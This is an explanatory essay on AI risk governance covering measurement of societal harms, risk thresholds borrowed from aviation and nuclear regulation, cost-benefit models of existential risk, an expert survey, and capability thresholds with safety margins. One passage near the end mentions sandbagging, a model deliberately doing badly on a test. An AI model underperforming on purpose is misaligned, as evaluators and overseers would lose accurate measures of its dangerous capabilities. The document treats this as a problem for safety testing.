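A trial with 10,000 people in each group would be large for psychology, but it could reliably detect a rise only if the rate reached about 1.4%, or about 4 million more victims among a billion users. So if a trial of that size finds "no significant effect", the product could still be harming hundreds of thousands of people.

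OpenAI is one of the few organisations with enough users for the larger trial. But it would also need data on outcomes such as hospital admissions, which chat records don't contain, and people in the comparison group could use another company's chatbot.

### Harms that build up slowly

Some harms are small each year but add up over a decade. Suppose a society can correct its mistakes as long as at least half of what people read comes from sources that check facts. If that share starts at 80% and falls by three points a year, it reaches the limit after ten years. A company that compares each new model only with the last one would find little change each time and miss the total decline.

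The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies this reasoning to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an *accumulative* one, in which smaller harms add up until they pass a critical threshold. These smaller harms are usually treated as matters of ethics or social impact. If Kasirzadeh is right, the harms a company leaves out of its catastrophic-risk assessment could still contribute to a catastrophe.

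Kulveit and colleagues describe one such route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, cultures and states need people to work, create and take part, which gives people influence over them. As AI systems take over those roles, institutions depend less on people, and people lose that influence. This can happen without a hostile AI system or any single dramatic advance. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the economic part as a chain much like an event tree: AI becomes capable, firms adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the risk management has to happen downstream of the developer, in how society adopts AI and supports people.

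*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques both arguments and points out that they assume technical progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. Voters and workers who notice the early steps may resist, in which case a projection from the first few years would overstate the harm. But people can't react to harms they don't notice, and slow harms are easy to miss, which is a reason to measure early, before anyone knows whether the trend will continue.

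### Several causes at once: young people's jobs

Employment is the first link in that chain with good data, and economists still disagree about what the data mean. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. They scored occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared trends. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones:

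0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of economy-wide job losses.

The 19% measures a difference between two groups of occupations, not the effect of AI. Exposed jobs also differ from other jobs in how much education they require, how easily people can do them from home and how they respond to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap shrinks when they control for education. Some of the trends had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT existed, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them, neither of which would be expected if interest rates were the cause. The paper calls its findings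 descriptive and makes no claim about how much of the gap AI caused.

*Generative AI* (2026), a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had also fallen more in exposed occupations. The headline of Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported this as 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that use AI intensively had about as many employees as expected from a comparison with other firms. If, for example, hires fall by 75,000 and departures fall by 70,000, only 5,000 jobs are lost. First jobs become harder to find even though people who already have jobs keep them.

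Comparing occupations helps avoid wrongly attributing a fall in youth hiring to AI. If hiring fell just as much in jobs with little exposure to AI, the cause would probably be something else, such as a weak economy.

The American and French results could both be accurate, because they measure different things in different countries. The American study counts young people in work, while the French one looks at new and ended contracts and at the total staff of firms that use AI. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury, concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect, because the technology is recent and firms have adopted it only modestly. AI can also create work by making firms more productive, and that effect may take longer to appear.

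Even with a firm estimate for AI as a whole, a developer would still have to work out its own share for its risk register. It could simply divide the total by market share, but employers who lost access to one model could switch to another, so the result may overstate the harm that one developer adds.

### Disagreement over what counts as harm

More data can't settle whether something is a harm at all. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that could *disempower* people, that is, leave them with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really theirs, or actions at odds with their values. Of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality.

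That count depends on the definition. Sharma and colleagues don't treat losing a skill as disempowering in itself, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A teacher who values skills for their own sake would count many more cases. Users rated the flagged conversations higher than average. Some had the chatbot write their romantic messages word for word. A few of them later regretted it, but others may have got what they wanted.

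Experts disagree too. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies to distressed users were acceptable, OpenAI found that they agreed only 71–77% of the time.

Two reasonable definitions of discrimination can conflict. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 500 in one group are qualified but only 250 in the other. A tool that selects every qualified applicant and no one else will select twice as many people from the first group. That is discriminatory if fairness means equal selection rates, but not if it means treating equally qualified people alike. So a company has to publish the definition it used along with its result.

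### Methods a company can use

None of this makes societal harm unmeasurable. Several methods give partial answers, and they have different weaknesses.

A *leading indicator* is something that changes before the harm does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap among young workers comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, so hiring rates should fall before total employment does. They publish a set of indicators meant to catch such changes early. Job advertisements would change even sooner, but they have become less reliable because AI makes it easy for employers to post jobs they have little intention of filling.

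Developers have usage data that nobody else has. Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool to classify conversations without people reading them. Among conversations that users had submitted as feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people who send feedback may have changed. Usage data show what people ask for but rarely what happens to them afterwards, so they are more useful when combined with outside records. The payroll study, for example, relied on Anthropic's usage data to separate jobs where AI replaces tasks from jobs where it assists with them. Ziosi and colleagues describe developers' disclosures as limited overall, which leaves outsiders unable to do much of this work.

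In a *staged rollout*, a company releases a product to some people first and uses the rest for comparison. Suppose it launches a companion chatbot in ten regions chosen at random and holds it back in ten others. Calls to crisis helplines rise from 100 to 112 per 100,000 people where the chatbot is available, and from 100 to 108 elsewhere. The chatbot then probably accounts for four of the 12 extra calls per 100,000 people. A staged rollout is the best way to separate a product's effect from other causes, because the other causes affect both groups. It works for harms that appear within weeks, but few companies would hold back a product for the years a slower harm can take to appear. It also works badly for measuring effects on jobs, because a firm that uses AI in one region can take customers from a firm in a comparison region.

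Surveys can cover things that no database records, such as whether rejected applicants knew that software had screened them, but they are poor at finding rare harms. At OpenAI's rate, a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users would be expected to include fewer than one person with signs of psychosis or mania. Surveys also measure opinion more easily than effect. DG Trésor cites one in which 62% of French people said that AI puts jobs at risk, which is good evidence that people are worried but very little evidence of how AI affects employment.

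In an *impact assessment*, an organisation works out whom a system could harm, and how, before using it, ideally by consulting those people. Older people might explain that they gave up on an application form because it asked for their graduation year. Rejection rates would not reveal this, because they never applied. The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from only a narrow class of organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). A developer that waits for its customers to do the assessments will therefore hear from few of the people affected.

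### Limits for discrimination and economic harm

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds for discrimination and socioeconomic disruption in the same framework as thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their example of discrimination is credit scoring, where a model's predictions can deny financial opportunities to many members of a group. They warn that bias in a model must be judged in context, since it doesn't always lead to discrimination and can even help prevent bad results. They also argue that frontier AI could have severe or irreversible effects on labour markets, especially if companies deploy powerful models without safeguards for people's welfare.

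It is easier to set a limit for discrimination than for the other harm, because a developer can test for discrimination before release. Suppose a company gives a screening model 5,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and the model shortlists 30% of the younger applicants and 27% of the older ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Among a million older applicants, it would keep 30,000 people off a shortlist. The company could set a limit of, say, one percentage point and not release the model until it met that limit.

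No such test exists for unemployment. A limit on job losses would have to rely on national statistics, which come out after a model is released, reflect many causes and combine the effects of all developers' models. Such a limit could prompt a government to act, but a company couldn't use it to decide whether to release a particular model.

### The objection from rights

A one-point limit still lets the model deprive 10,000 of every million older applicants of a place. Many lawyers think that a company has no right to choose such a number. Ziosi and colleagues cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2025) for the view that harms to human rights are hard to estimate clearly, and add that qualitative scales don't solve the problem.

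The objection goes beyond measurement, because risk management adds harms together, reduces the total and accepts what remains, while a right belongs to each person separately. If a hiring tool rejects someone because of her religion, the employer can't defend itself by showing that it treated 999 other people fairly or that the total harm was within its limit. The Oxford Law Blogs make a related point about the AI Act, which tells providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the residual risk is "acceptable", a term from product safety rather than from a bill of rights. Almada and Petit warn in *The EU AI Act* (2025) that combining product safety law with fundamental rights law can fail if lawmakers ignore how differently the two work. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, think the Act may protect fundamental rights far less than it promises.

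One reply is that the law already weighs most rights against other interests. A government may restrict free speech or privacy if the restriction is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. But a court applying this test asks the government to justify each restriction, and a company doesn't provide that kind of justification by meeting a numerical limit.

People often need numbers to discover that someone has violated a right. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, so only the comparison of 5,000 pairs reveals that age was the reason. Courts accept statistics as evidence of indirect discrimination. If a company refused to measure rights in this way, most victims would not know they had a complaint.

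The objection is therefore a sound reason not to treat any number of violations as acceptable, but it doesn't rule out counting them. A company could keep the one-point gap as its threshold for withholding the model and still treat every confirmed case below that threshold as a wrong it must correct.

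## Setting a limit on acceptable risk

A limit on catastrophes has to be a probability because nobody can measure a catastrophe in advance. An age gap is different, since a company can measure it before release and enforce a one-point limit.

### What a complete threshold states

A risk threshold has the form

P(H ≥ S during t) ≤ p

Here H is the harm that a given source causes, S is a level of severity, t is a period and p is the highest acceptable probability. For example, a regulator might require that the chance of an incident that kills at least 1,000 people not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year. This rule sets S, t and p but is incomplete because it doesn't specify the source. Suppose five companies run four models each, and every one of them poses the maximum risk allowed.

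| The limit applies to | Industry's risk in a year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | 1 in 500 | 2% |
| Each company | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5% |
| The whole industry | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |

A limit per model therefore allows 20 times as much risk as the same limit for the industry.

The period a risk limit covers matters as much as the probability it allows. A chance of 1 in 10,000 a month is about 1 in 830 a year. A short period can also exclude some harms altogether. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that a 12-month period would suit the business calendar but miss harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

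Whoever sets a threshold also has to state which harms it covers. US rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 the regulator replaced these with a limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total allowed risk stayed about the same, although the rules would seem three times as lax to someone who compared only the numbers.

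A risk threshold also needs to specify where harm counts and which causes it covers. US nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. AI companies sell their services worldwide, so Koessler and colleagues think their thresholds may need to cover harm anywhere. They suggest that a threshold could count only direct effects, such as harm to the victims of a user's attack, and leave out indirect ones, such as workers losing their jobs to AI.

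Few existing limits for AI specify both the severity of a harm and its acceptable probability. California's definition of a catastrophe gives only a severity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still gives the framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because OpenAI attaches no probability to any specific risk in it.

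### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

US aviation guidance says that the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. That gave a target of one in ten million per flight-hour for all system failures together. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target equally among them.

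The UK nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

An AI company could apply the same rule. Suppose its model has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a better filter would cut this to 1 in 50,000. The filter would save an average of 0.03 lives a year, worth $300,000 if the regulator values a life at $10 million. If the filter costs $600,000 a year, the company would probably have to install it, because a cost of twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If it costs $30 million, the company could probably refuse. At $3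 million the answer is unclear, and critics complain that ALARP is vague. Its advantage is that a company can't stop improving safety as soon as its risk falls below the upper limit.

Both nuclear figures concern *individual risk*, the yearly chance that one person dies. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts this with *societal risk*, the probability of an event that kills many people. A limit on individual risk alone would be a poor safeguard against AI catastrophes. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of killing 10 million of the world's 8 billion people, the average person's yearly risk is 1 in 8 million, well within the "broadly acceptable" range.

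Many regulators therefore also limit societal risk, often with a curve that sets a lower maximum frequency for disasters that kill more people. Engineers call this graph an F/N diagram because it plots the frequency (F) of events that kill at least N people. The Dutch limit for nuclear plants falls especially steeply as the number of deaths rises.

| Deaths | Highest acceptable chance per year | Chance × deaths |
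|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

The Dutch rule requires a disaster that kills ten times as many people to be 100 times less likely. A rule based only on the expected number of deaths would require it to be just ten times less likely, so the Dutch rule reflects an extra aversion to large accidents.

The rule stops making sense at the scale of the worst AI risks. It would allow an event that kills 100,000 people a chance of at most 1 in 10 trillion a year. The biosecurity specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey estimated the existing risk of a human-caused epidemic of that size at 0.3% a year, 30 billion times higher.

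Regulators also disagree about societal risk. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, UK limits on transporting dangerous substances allow a chance of 1 in a million a year, while Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels allow 1 in 100 billion. Regulators agree more on individual risk, for which many use 1 in a million a year.

### Where the analogy fails

People from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed limits on acceptable risk with AI developers at the AI Action Summit. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants pointed to obstacles such as the lack of accident data. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people started to discuss limits for it.

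Engineers in other industries have estimated the risk of rare disasters despite having little data on them. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study used fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a nuclear catastrophe without a long record of meltdowns. Aviation engineers can't observe billions of flight-hours before they certify an aircraft, but they can calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. If three independent units each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and engineers can measure each unit's failure rate in a laboratory.

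But the method requires engineers to know in advance how the system can fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that this condition doesn't hold for general-purpose AI in open-ended environments. The method also requires the parts to fail independently, but AI safeguards often don't. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the flight-hour. A million requests for recipes are less dangerous than one request from a terrorist, so a limit on risk per request would mean little.

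The structure of these older limits therefore transfers to AI better than the numbers do. An AI regulator can copy the upper limit, the lower limit and the duty to keep reducing risk between them, but nobody could check whether an AI system met a limit of "one in a billion".

### Three ways to derive a number

Most regulators seem to have relied on precedent, copying their limits from other industries or countries. This is quick and easy to defend, but the limit depends heavily on whom they copy, as the Swiss and UK figures show. Regulators can also compare a technology with its competitor, as US nuclear regulators did with coal. Ziosi and colleagues note that European transport regulators have a similar rule, under which a new system may add no more risk than the existing state of the art. Such comparisons aren't possible for a technology with no close predecessor.

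One corporate precedent for a risk limit is *risk-bearing capacity*, the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability. It is a bad guide to public safety because a company that caused a pandemic could lose only what it owns, which is far less than the victims would lose.

Few regulators have set a limit by systematically weighing harms against benefits, but shipping regulators have. They calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Suppose the ratio were one death per $1 billion of revenue. An AI company with annual revenue of $50 billion would then be allowed 50 expected deaths a year, the same expected number as from a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of killing a million people. The company's allowance would grow with its sales. Revenue would also leave out benefits such as scientific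 discoveries that other people use for free.

Economists have tried to weigh AI's benefits more directly. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing human extinction for each year it runs. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly extinction risk, g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The expected loss is then 1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should start the AI. If the risk were 2%, the loss would be 12% and society should never start it.

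As people get richer, v rises, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop running the AI when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it will be 57% richer and will have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

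Jones's second model treats extinction as a one-off risk that society takes when it adopts AI. Jones compares 10% growth with the usual 2%, and also considers an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

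Longer lives matter so much because they and extinction risk are both measured in years of life. Wealth has limited value when γ is above 1, so even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

These figures are enormous by the standards of other industries. A one-off risk of 4.9% equals a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 repeated for about 500 years. But Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, and leaves out the options to spend money on safety or wait until the risk falls. So 4.9% is the most that would be worth risking if nobody could make AI any safer, and a company could not accept that level while cheap safeguards were available. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, an assumption many would reject.

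The results also depend heavily on the assumptions. Jones describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up", and the cutoffs in the table range from 1.9% to 57%. Putting more weight on future generations lowers the cutoff if AI only makes people richer, but can raise it above 90% if AI also makes them live longer. The model is much more useful for showing which assumptions people need to argue about than for setting a legal limit.

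Cost-benefit analysis is a clearer guide to how much effort to put into safety. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations are given no weight. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. *Longtermism's Limited Role* (Shulman and Thornley) also argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

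Ziosi and colleagues are more sceptical of the method. They consider it poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms badly.

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, argued that analysts must consider how society evaluates risk. One way is to look at the risks people already accept, as UK regulators have done with driving. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, whereas someone who dies from a virus that a stranger made with an AI model did not choose the risk and may never have used the model.

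The alternative is to ask people directly, but the questions are hard to word. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) has respondents use a slider to say how likely AI is to cause human extinction in the next decade or two. The slider moves from 0% in steps of 1%, so nobody can choose 1 in 10,000. More importantly, the question is about how large people think the risk is, and someone who answers 5% might find that acceptable or outrageous. Another question, on whether AI progress should speed up, continue, slow down or pause, comes closer to measuring tolerance but doesn't produce a number.

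To put a number on the risk people would accept, a survey would have to offer them a trade, such as getting a cure for a common cancer ten years earlier in return for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic. Their answers would depend on which benefit the researchers chose and whether they understood the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Public input may therefore be better for deciding which trade-offs are fair than for setting the exact limit.

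### Sharing an industry limit among 20 models

Suppose a regulator has settled on a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the whole industry, and 20 models share it equally:

1/10,000 ÷ 20 = 5 in a million per model per year

The chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe can't be greater than the sum of the models' separate chances, so the industry stays within its limit even if all the models share a flaw. However, two models could cause a catastrophe together, for instance if one finds a weakness in a power grid's software and the other exploits it. Someone would have to count that risk against one of the models.

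Dividing the limit equally among models is simple but arbitrary, because a model with 500 million users gets the same allowance as one with 5,000. If ten more models are released, each share falls to 3.3 in a million, and an existing model could exceed its limit without having changed. A company could also double its allowance by releasing its model in two versions. Dividing the limit among companies instead would prevent this, but each new company would then reduce every other company's allowance.

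A harder problem is showing that a model meets the limit. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p, the chance of seeing none in n model-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true risk is within the limit, a regulator needs enough accident-free years that a model exactly at the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record:

(1 − 0.000005)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.000005 = 600,000 model-years

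With 20 models, that would take 30,000 years. Three years without a catastrophe would show only that the risk is below about 5% per model per year, which is 10,000 times the limit.

A catastrophe would be much more informative than the absence of one. If every model were exactly at the limit, the chance of a catastrophe in those three years would be about 1 in 3,300. A single catastrophe would therefore be strong evidence that the industry had exceeded its limit, though that evidence would come too late to prevent the harm.

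Near misses give an earlier warning. If one near miss in 1,000 turns into a catastrophe, the limit allows one near miss per 200 model-years, or one a decade across all 20 models. If the regulator saw several in a year, it would know that the risk was too high or that it had underestimated how often near misses end harmlessly. The 1 in 1,000 figure is an estimate, so the regulator still depends on a risk model.

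### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use risk thresholds without relying on them too much. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit, given certain safeguards. That level becomes a capability threshold, and the company bases its decisions mainly on capability tests. It may also compare its risk estimate with the risk threshold, but only as one consideration among several.

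The earlier fraud example, in which criminals impersonate a chief executive, can be worked backwards in this way. With AI, the criminals make 1,200 attempts a year at $10 million each. Half of their messages reach someone who can make payments, and the bank lets 20% of the payments through. If b is the share of employees who believe the message, and losses without AI are $100 million, the added harm is

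1,200 × 50% × b × 20% × $10 million − $100 million = $1.2 billion × b − $100 million

If the company accepts at most $100 million of added harm, b must not exceed 16.7%. The company can then test each new model with staged calls and add safeguards if the model fools more than one employee in six, without estimating fraud losses each time.

The proposal depends on three assumptions. The first is that society cares about harm, and about capability only as a sign of it. The second is that risk estimates are currently too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, while capability tests are much less uncertain. The third is that a risk model can translate between risk and capability well enough to be useful.

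If these premises hold, the proposal lets a company measure harm from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, so it doesn't accidentally tolerate far more harm from one than from the other. Regulators can also set a limit on harm without prescribing safeguards that may soon be out of date.

The main objection is that setting capability thresholds this way still relies on the unreliable estimate, only at an earlier stage. In the fraud example, suppose AI also helps criminals make the payments look routine, so that the bank lets 40% through. The capability threshold then falls from 16.7% to 8.3%. That is below the 10% of employees who believed the message without AI, so a model that added nothing to persuasion would already be over the limit. A precise test result can hide this uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates are unreliable, so they want risk thresholds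 to inform capability thresholds, not determine them.

But "inform" gives a company a lot of freedom. Under the proposal, a company could find that its capability threshold allows too much risk and leave it unchanged, because the capability is very beneficial or because it has good reason to distrust the estimate. A company under commercial pressure would make those arguments whether or not they were true. Requiring the company to publish the estimate and its reason for overriding it would make this freedom harder to abuse.

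A company can also game the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate separate steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that none of them can manipulate the total. Another objection is that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose technology, or fairly hold its developer responsible for all of them. In response, they suggest restricting the threshold to certain harms, especially single large events for which no intermediate developer could be held accountable. They also concede that it is hard to agree on the value of a life or on how cautious to be. But companies already make those judgements, usually without saying so, whenever they release a model.

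*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) tries to follow the proposal and derive minimum thresholds that all companies could share, with mixed results. For cyberattacks, it builds a working model that starts from existing losses. The paper puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion would be 0.2% of the central figure, too little to notice in the total. Many of the model's other inputs are the paper's own illustrative guesses. For biological weapons, the paper finds too little evidence to defend any number.

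Anterola and colleagues also multiply the added harm by a factor for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public service, less than 1 for restricted access and potentially more than 1 if anyone can download the model. The same capability can therefore be acceptable under restricted access but not in a downloadable model, so a single capability threshold for all releases would be too strict for some or too lax for others.

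### The OECD and Oxford survey

The broadest evidence on what experts think of these ideas comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Of the 379 experts invited in September and October 2024, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

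| Statement about risk thresholds | Average |
|---|---|
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Different harms should have different thresholds | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy a model | 1.22 |
| There should be a level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between the two levels, companies should follow the ALARP principle | 0.90 |
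| Expert opinion should be a basis for the thresholds | 0.63 |
| Limits in other industries should be a basis | 0.61 |
| Cost-benefit analysis should be a basis | 0.59 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| The risks people accept in daily life should be a basis | −0.02 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |

The experts liked the structure of the UK nuclear limits but gave weak and nearly equal support to expert opinion, precedent and cost-benefit analysis as ways of setting the numbers. They also leaned towards the view that other industries' limits don't apply to AI (0.82), even though they mildly favoured using those limits as a basis. These views are consistent if the experts want to borrow the reasoning behind the limits but not the figures.

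The survey only partly supports Koessler and colleagues' proposal. Respondents were much keener on using risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions directly than on using them to set capability thresholds, the use the proposal prioritizes. They were also about as worried by the limits of capability tests (1.21) as by the lack of reliable risk estimates (1.23). This casts some doubt on the premise that capability tests are much more dependable than risk estimates, although similar concern about the two doesn't prove they are equally prone to error.

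Respondents' average score was 0.00 on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically be barred from release. They agreed far more strongly that the company should examine the model further before deploying it (1.49) and that companies may play down risks to stay within the limits (1.44). Respondents thus wanted thresholds to have consequences, but did not trust the risk estimates enough to base release decisions on them alone.

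Schuett and colleagues warn that asking detailed questions about thresholds may have suggested to respondents that thresholds are desirable. The experts were not a random sample, and only 116 finished the survey. Schuett also co-wrote the proposal, and the background material took its definition of a risk threshold partly from that paper. The answers are now two years old and predate the incidents of 2026 and the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

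## Capability thresholds as stand-ins for risk

Companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, the levels of model ability that trigger safeguards or a halt. Because these thresholds stand in for risk, one is useful only if the company can explain why a model below it poses an acceptable risk.

### From acceptable risk to a trigger score

A full explanation has five steps. In the fraud example, where criminals impersonate a chief executive, they look like this:

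1. **Acceptable risk.** The company accepts at most $100 million a year of added fraud.
2. **Harm scenario.** Criminals use the model to ask someone in the finance department for an urgent payment.
3. **Ability.** Working backwards from the limit, the harm becomes too large once the model fools more than 16.7% of the employees it reaches.
4. **Test.** Staged calls to real employees take months to arrange, so the company wants a quicker test on paid volunteers. Suppose that three earlier models fooled 11%, 12% and 13% of employees, and 22%, 24% and 26% of volunteers. Volunteers are about twice as easy to fool, so the danger point on the quick test is about 33%.
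5. **Trigger.** The company sets the score at which it will act below 33%. The gap is the *safety margin*.

The size of the margin depends on what could make the score too low. With 900 volunteers, chance alone can move the result by about 3 points either way. Users may find better instructions for the model than the testers did, which might add another 3 points. The model may also gain 3 points from new tools before anyone tests it again. The trigger is then

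33 − 3 − 3 − 3 = 24%

A model that scores 24% would probably fool only 12% of employees and add $44 million of fraud, which is less than half the limit. The company still acts because the actual amount of fraud could be much higher.

The company can't widen the margin indefinitely. Criminals without AI fool 10% of employees, which corresponds to fooling 20% of volunteers. Another 5 points of margin would lower the trigger to 19%, and a model that gave criminals no help would exceed it.

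### Where the derivation can fail

| Step | What can go wrong | In the fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | The company adjusts the limit to suit a model it has already built | The limit rises to $200 million after a model reaches $150 million |
| Harm scenario | Attackers take another route | The model is better at blackmail, which nobody tests |
| Ability | The rest of the risk model is wrong | Banks let through 40% of the payments, not 20% |
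| Test | The score stops tracking the ability | A new model fools accountants as easily as volunteers |
| Trigger | The margin is too small | Better instructions add 12 points, not 3 |

A safety margin mostly protects against errors in the last two steps. If banks let through twice as many payments as the company assumed, the danger point on the volunteer test falls from 33% to about 17%. The 24% trigger would then be above the danger point, and using more volunteers or better testers would not reveal the problem.

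Testing has its own pitfalls. Suppose a model completes a hacking task on 20% of its attempts. If an attacker can let it try ten times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

Testers who allow a model only one attempt would therefore greatly understate the danger. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging among its "research categories", risks for which the company is still developing threat models and tests.

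Anthropic's experience also shows how hard it is to justify a particular margin. Its first policy required a sixfold buffer, so tests had to give warning well before a model scaled up six times could reach the danger level. The company later found that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions because its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. The 2024 policy replaced the figure with a requirement for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic therefore no longer promises a buffer that nobody could verify, but outsiders have much less to check.

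### What a wrong alarm costs

A *false alarm* occurs when a model exceeds the trigger but is not dangerous, and a *missed alarm* when a dangerous model stays below it. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed one, and p the chance that the model is past the danger point. The company should act if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm delays a release and costs $20 million, while a missed alarm leads to $200 million of fraud. The company should then delay the release whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 9%. If a missed alarm would instead add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million people, its expected cost is $10 billion, valuing each life at $10 million, and the company should delay at a chance of only 0.2%. The safety margin should therefore be much wider for a pandemic than for fraud, even if the two tests are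 equally accurate.

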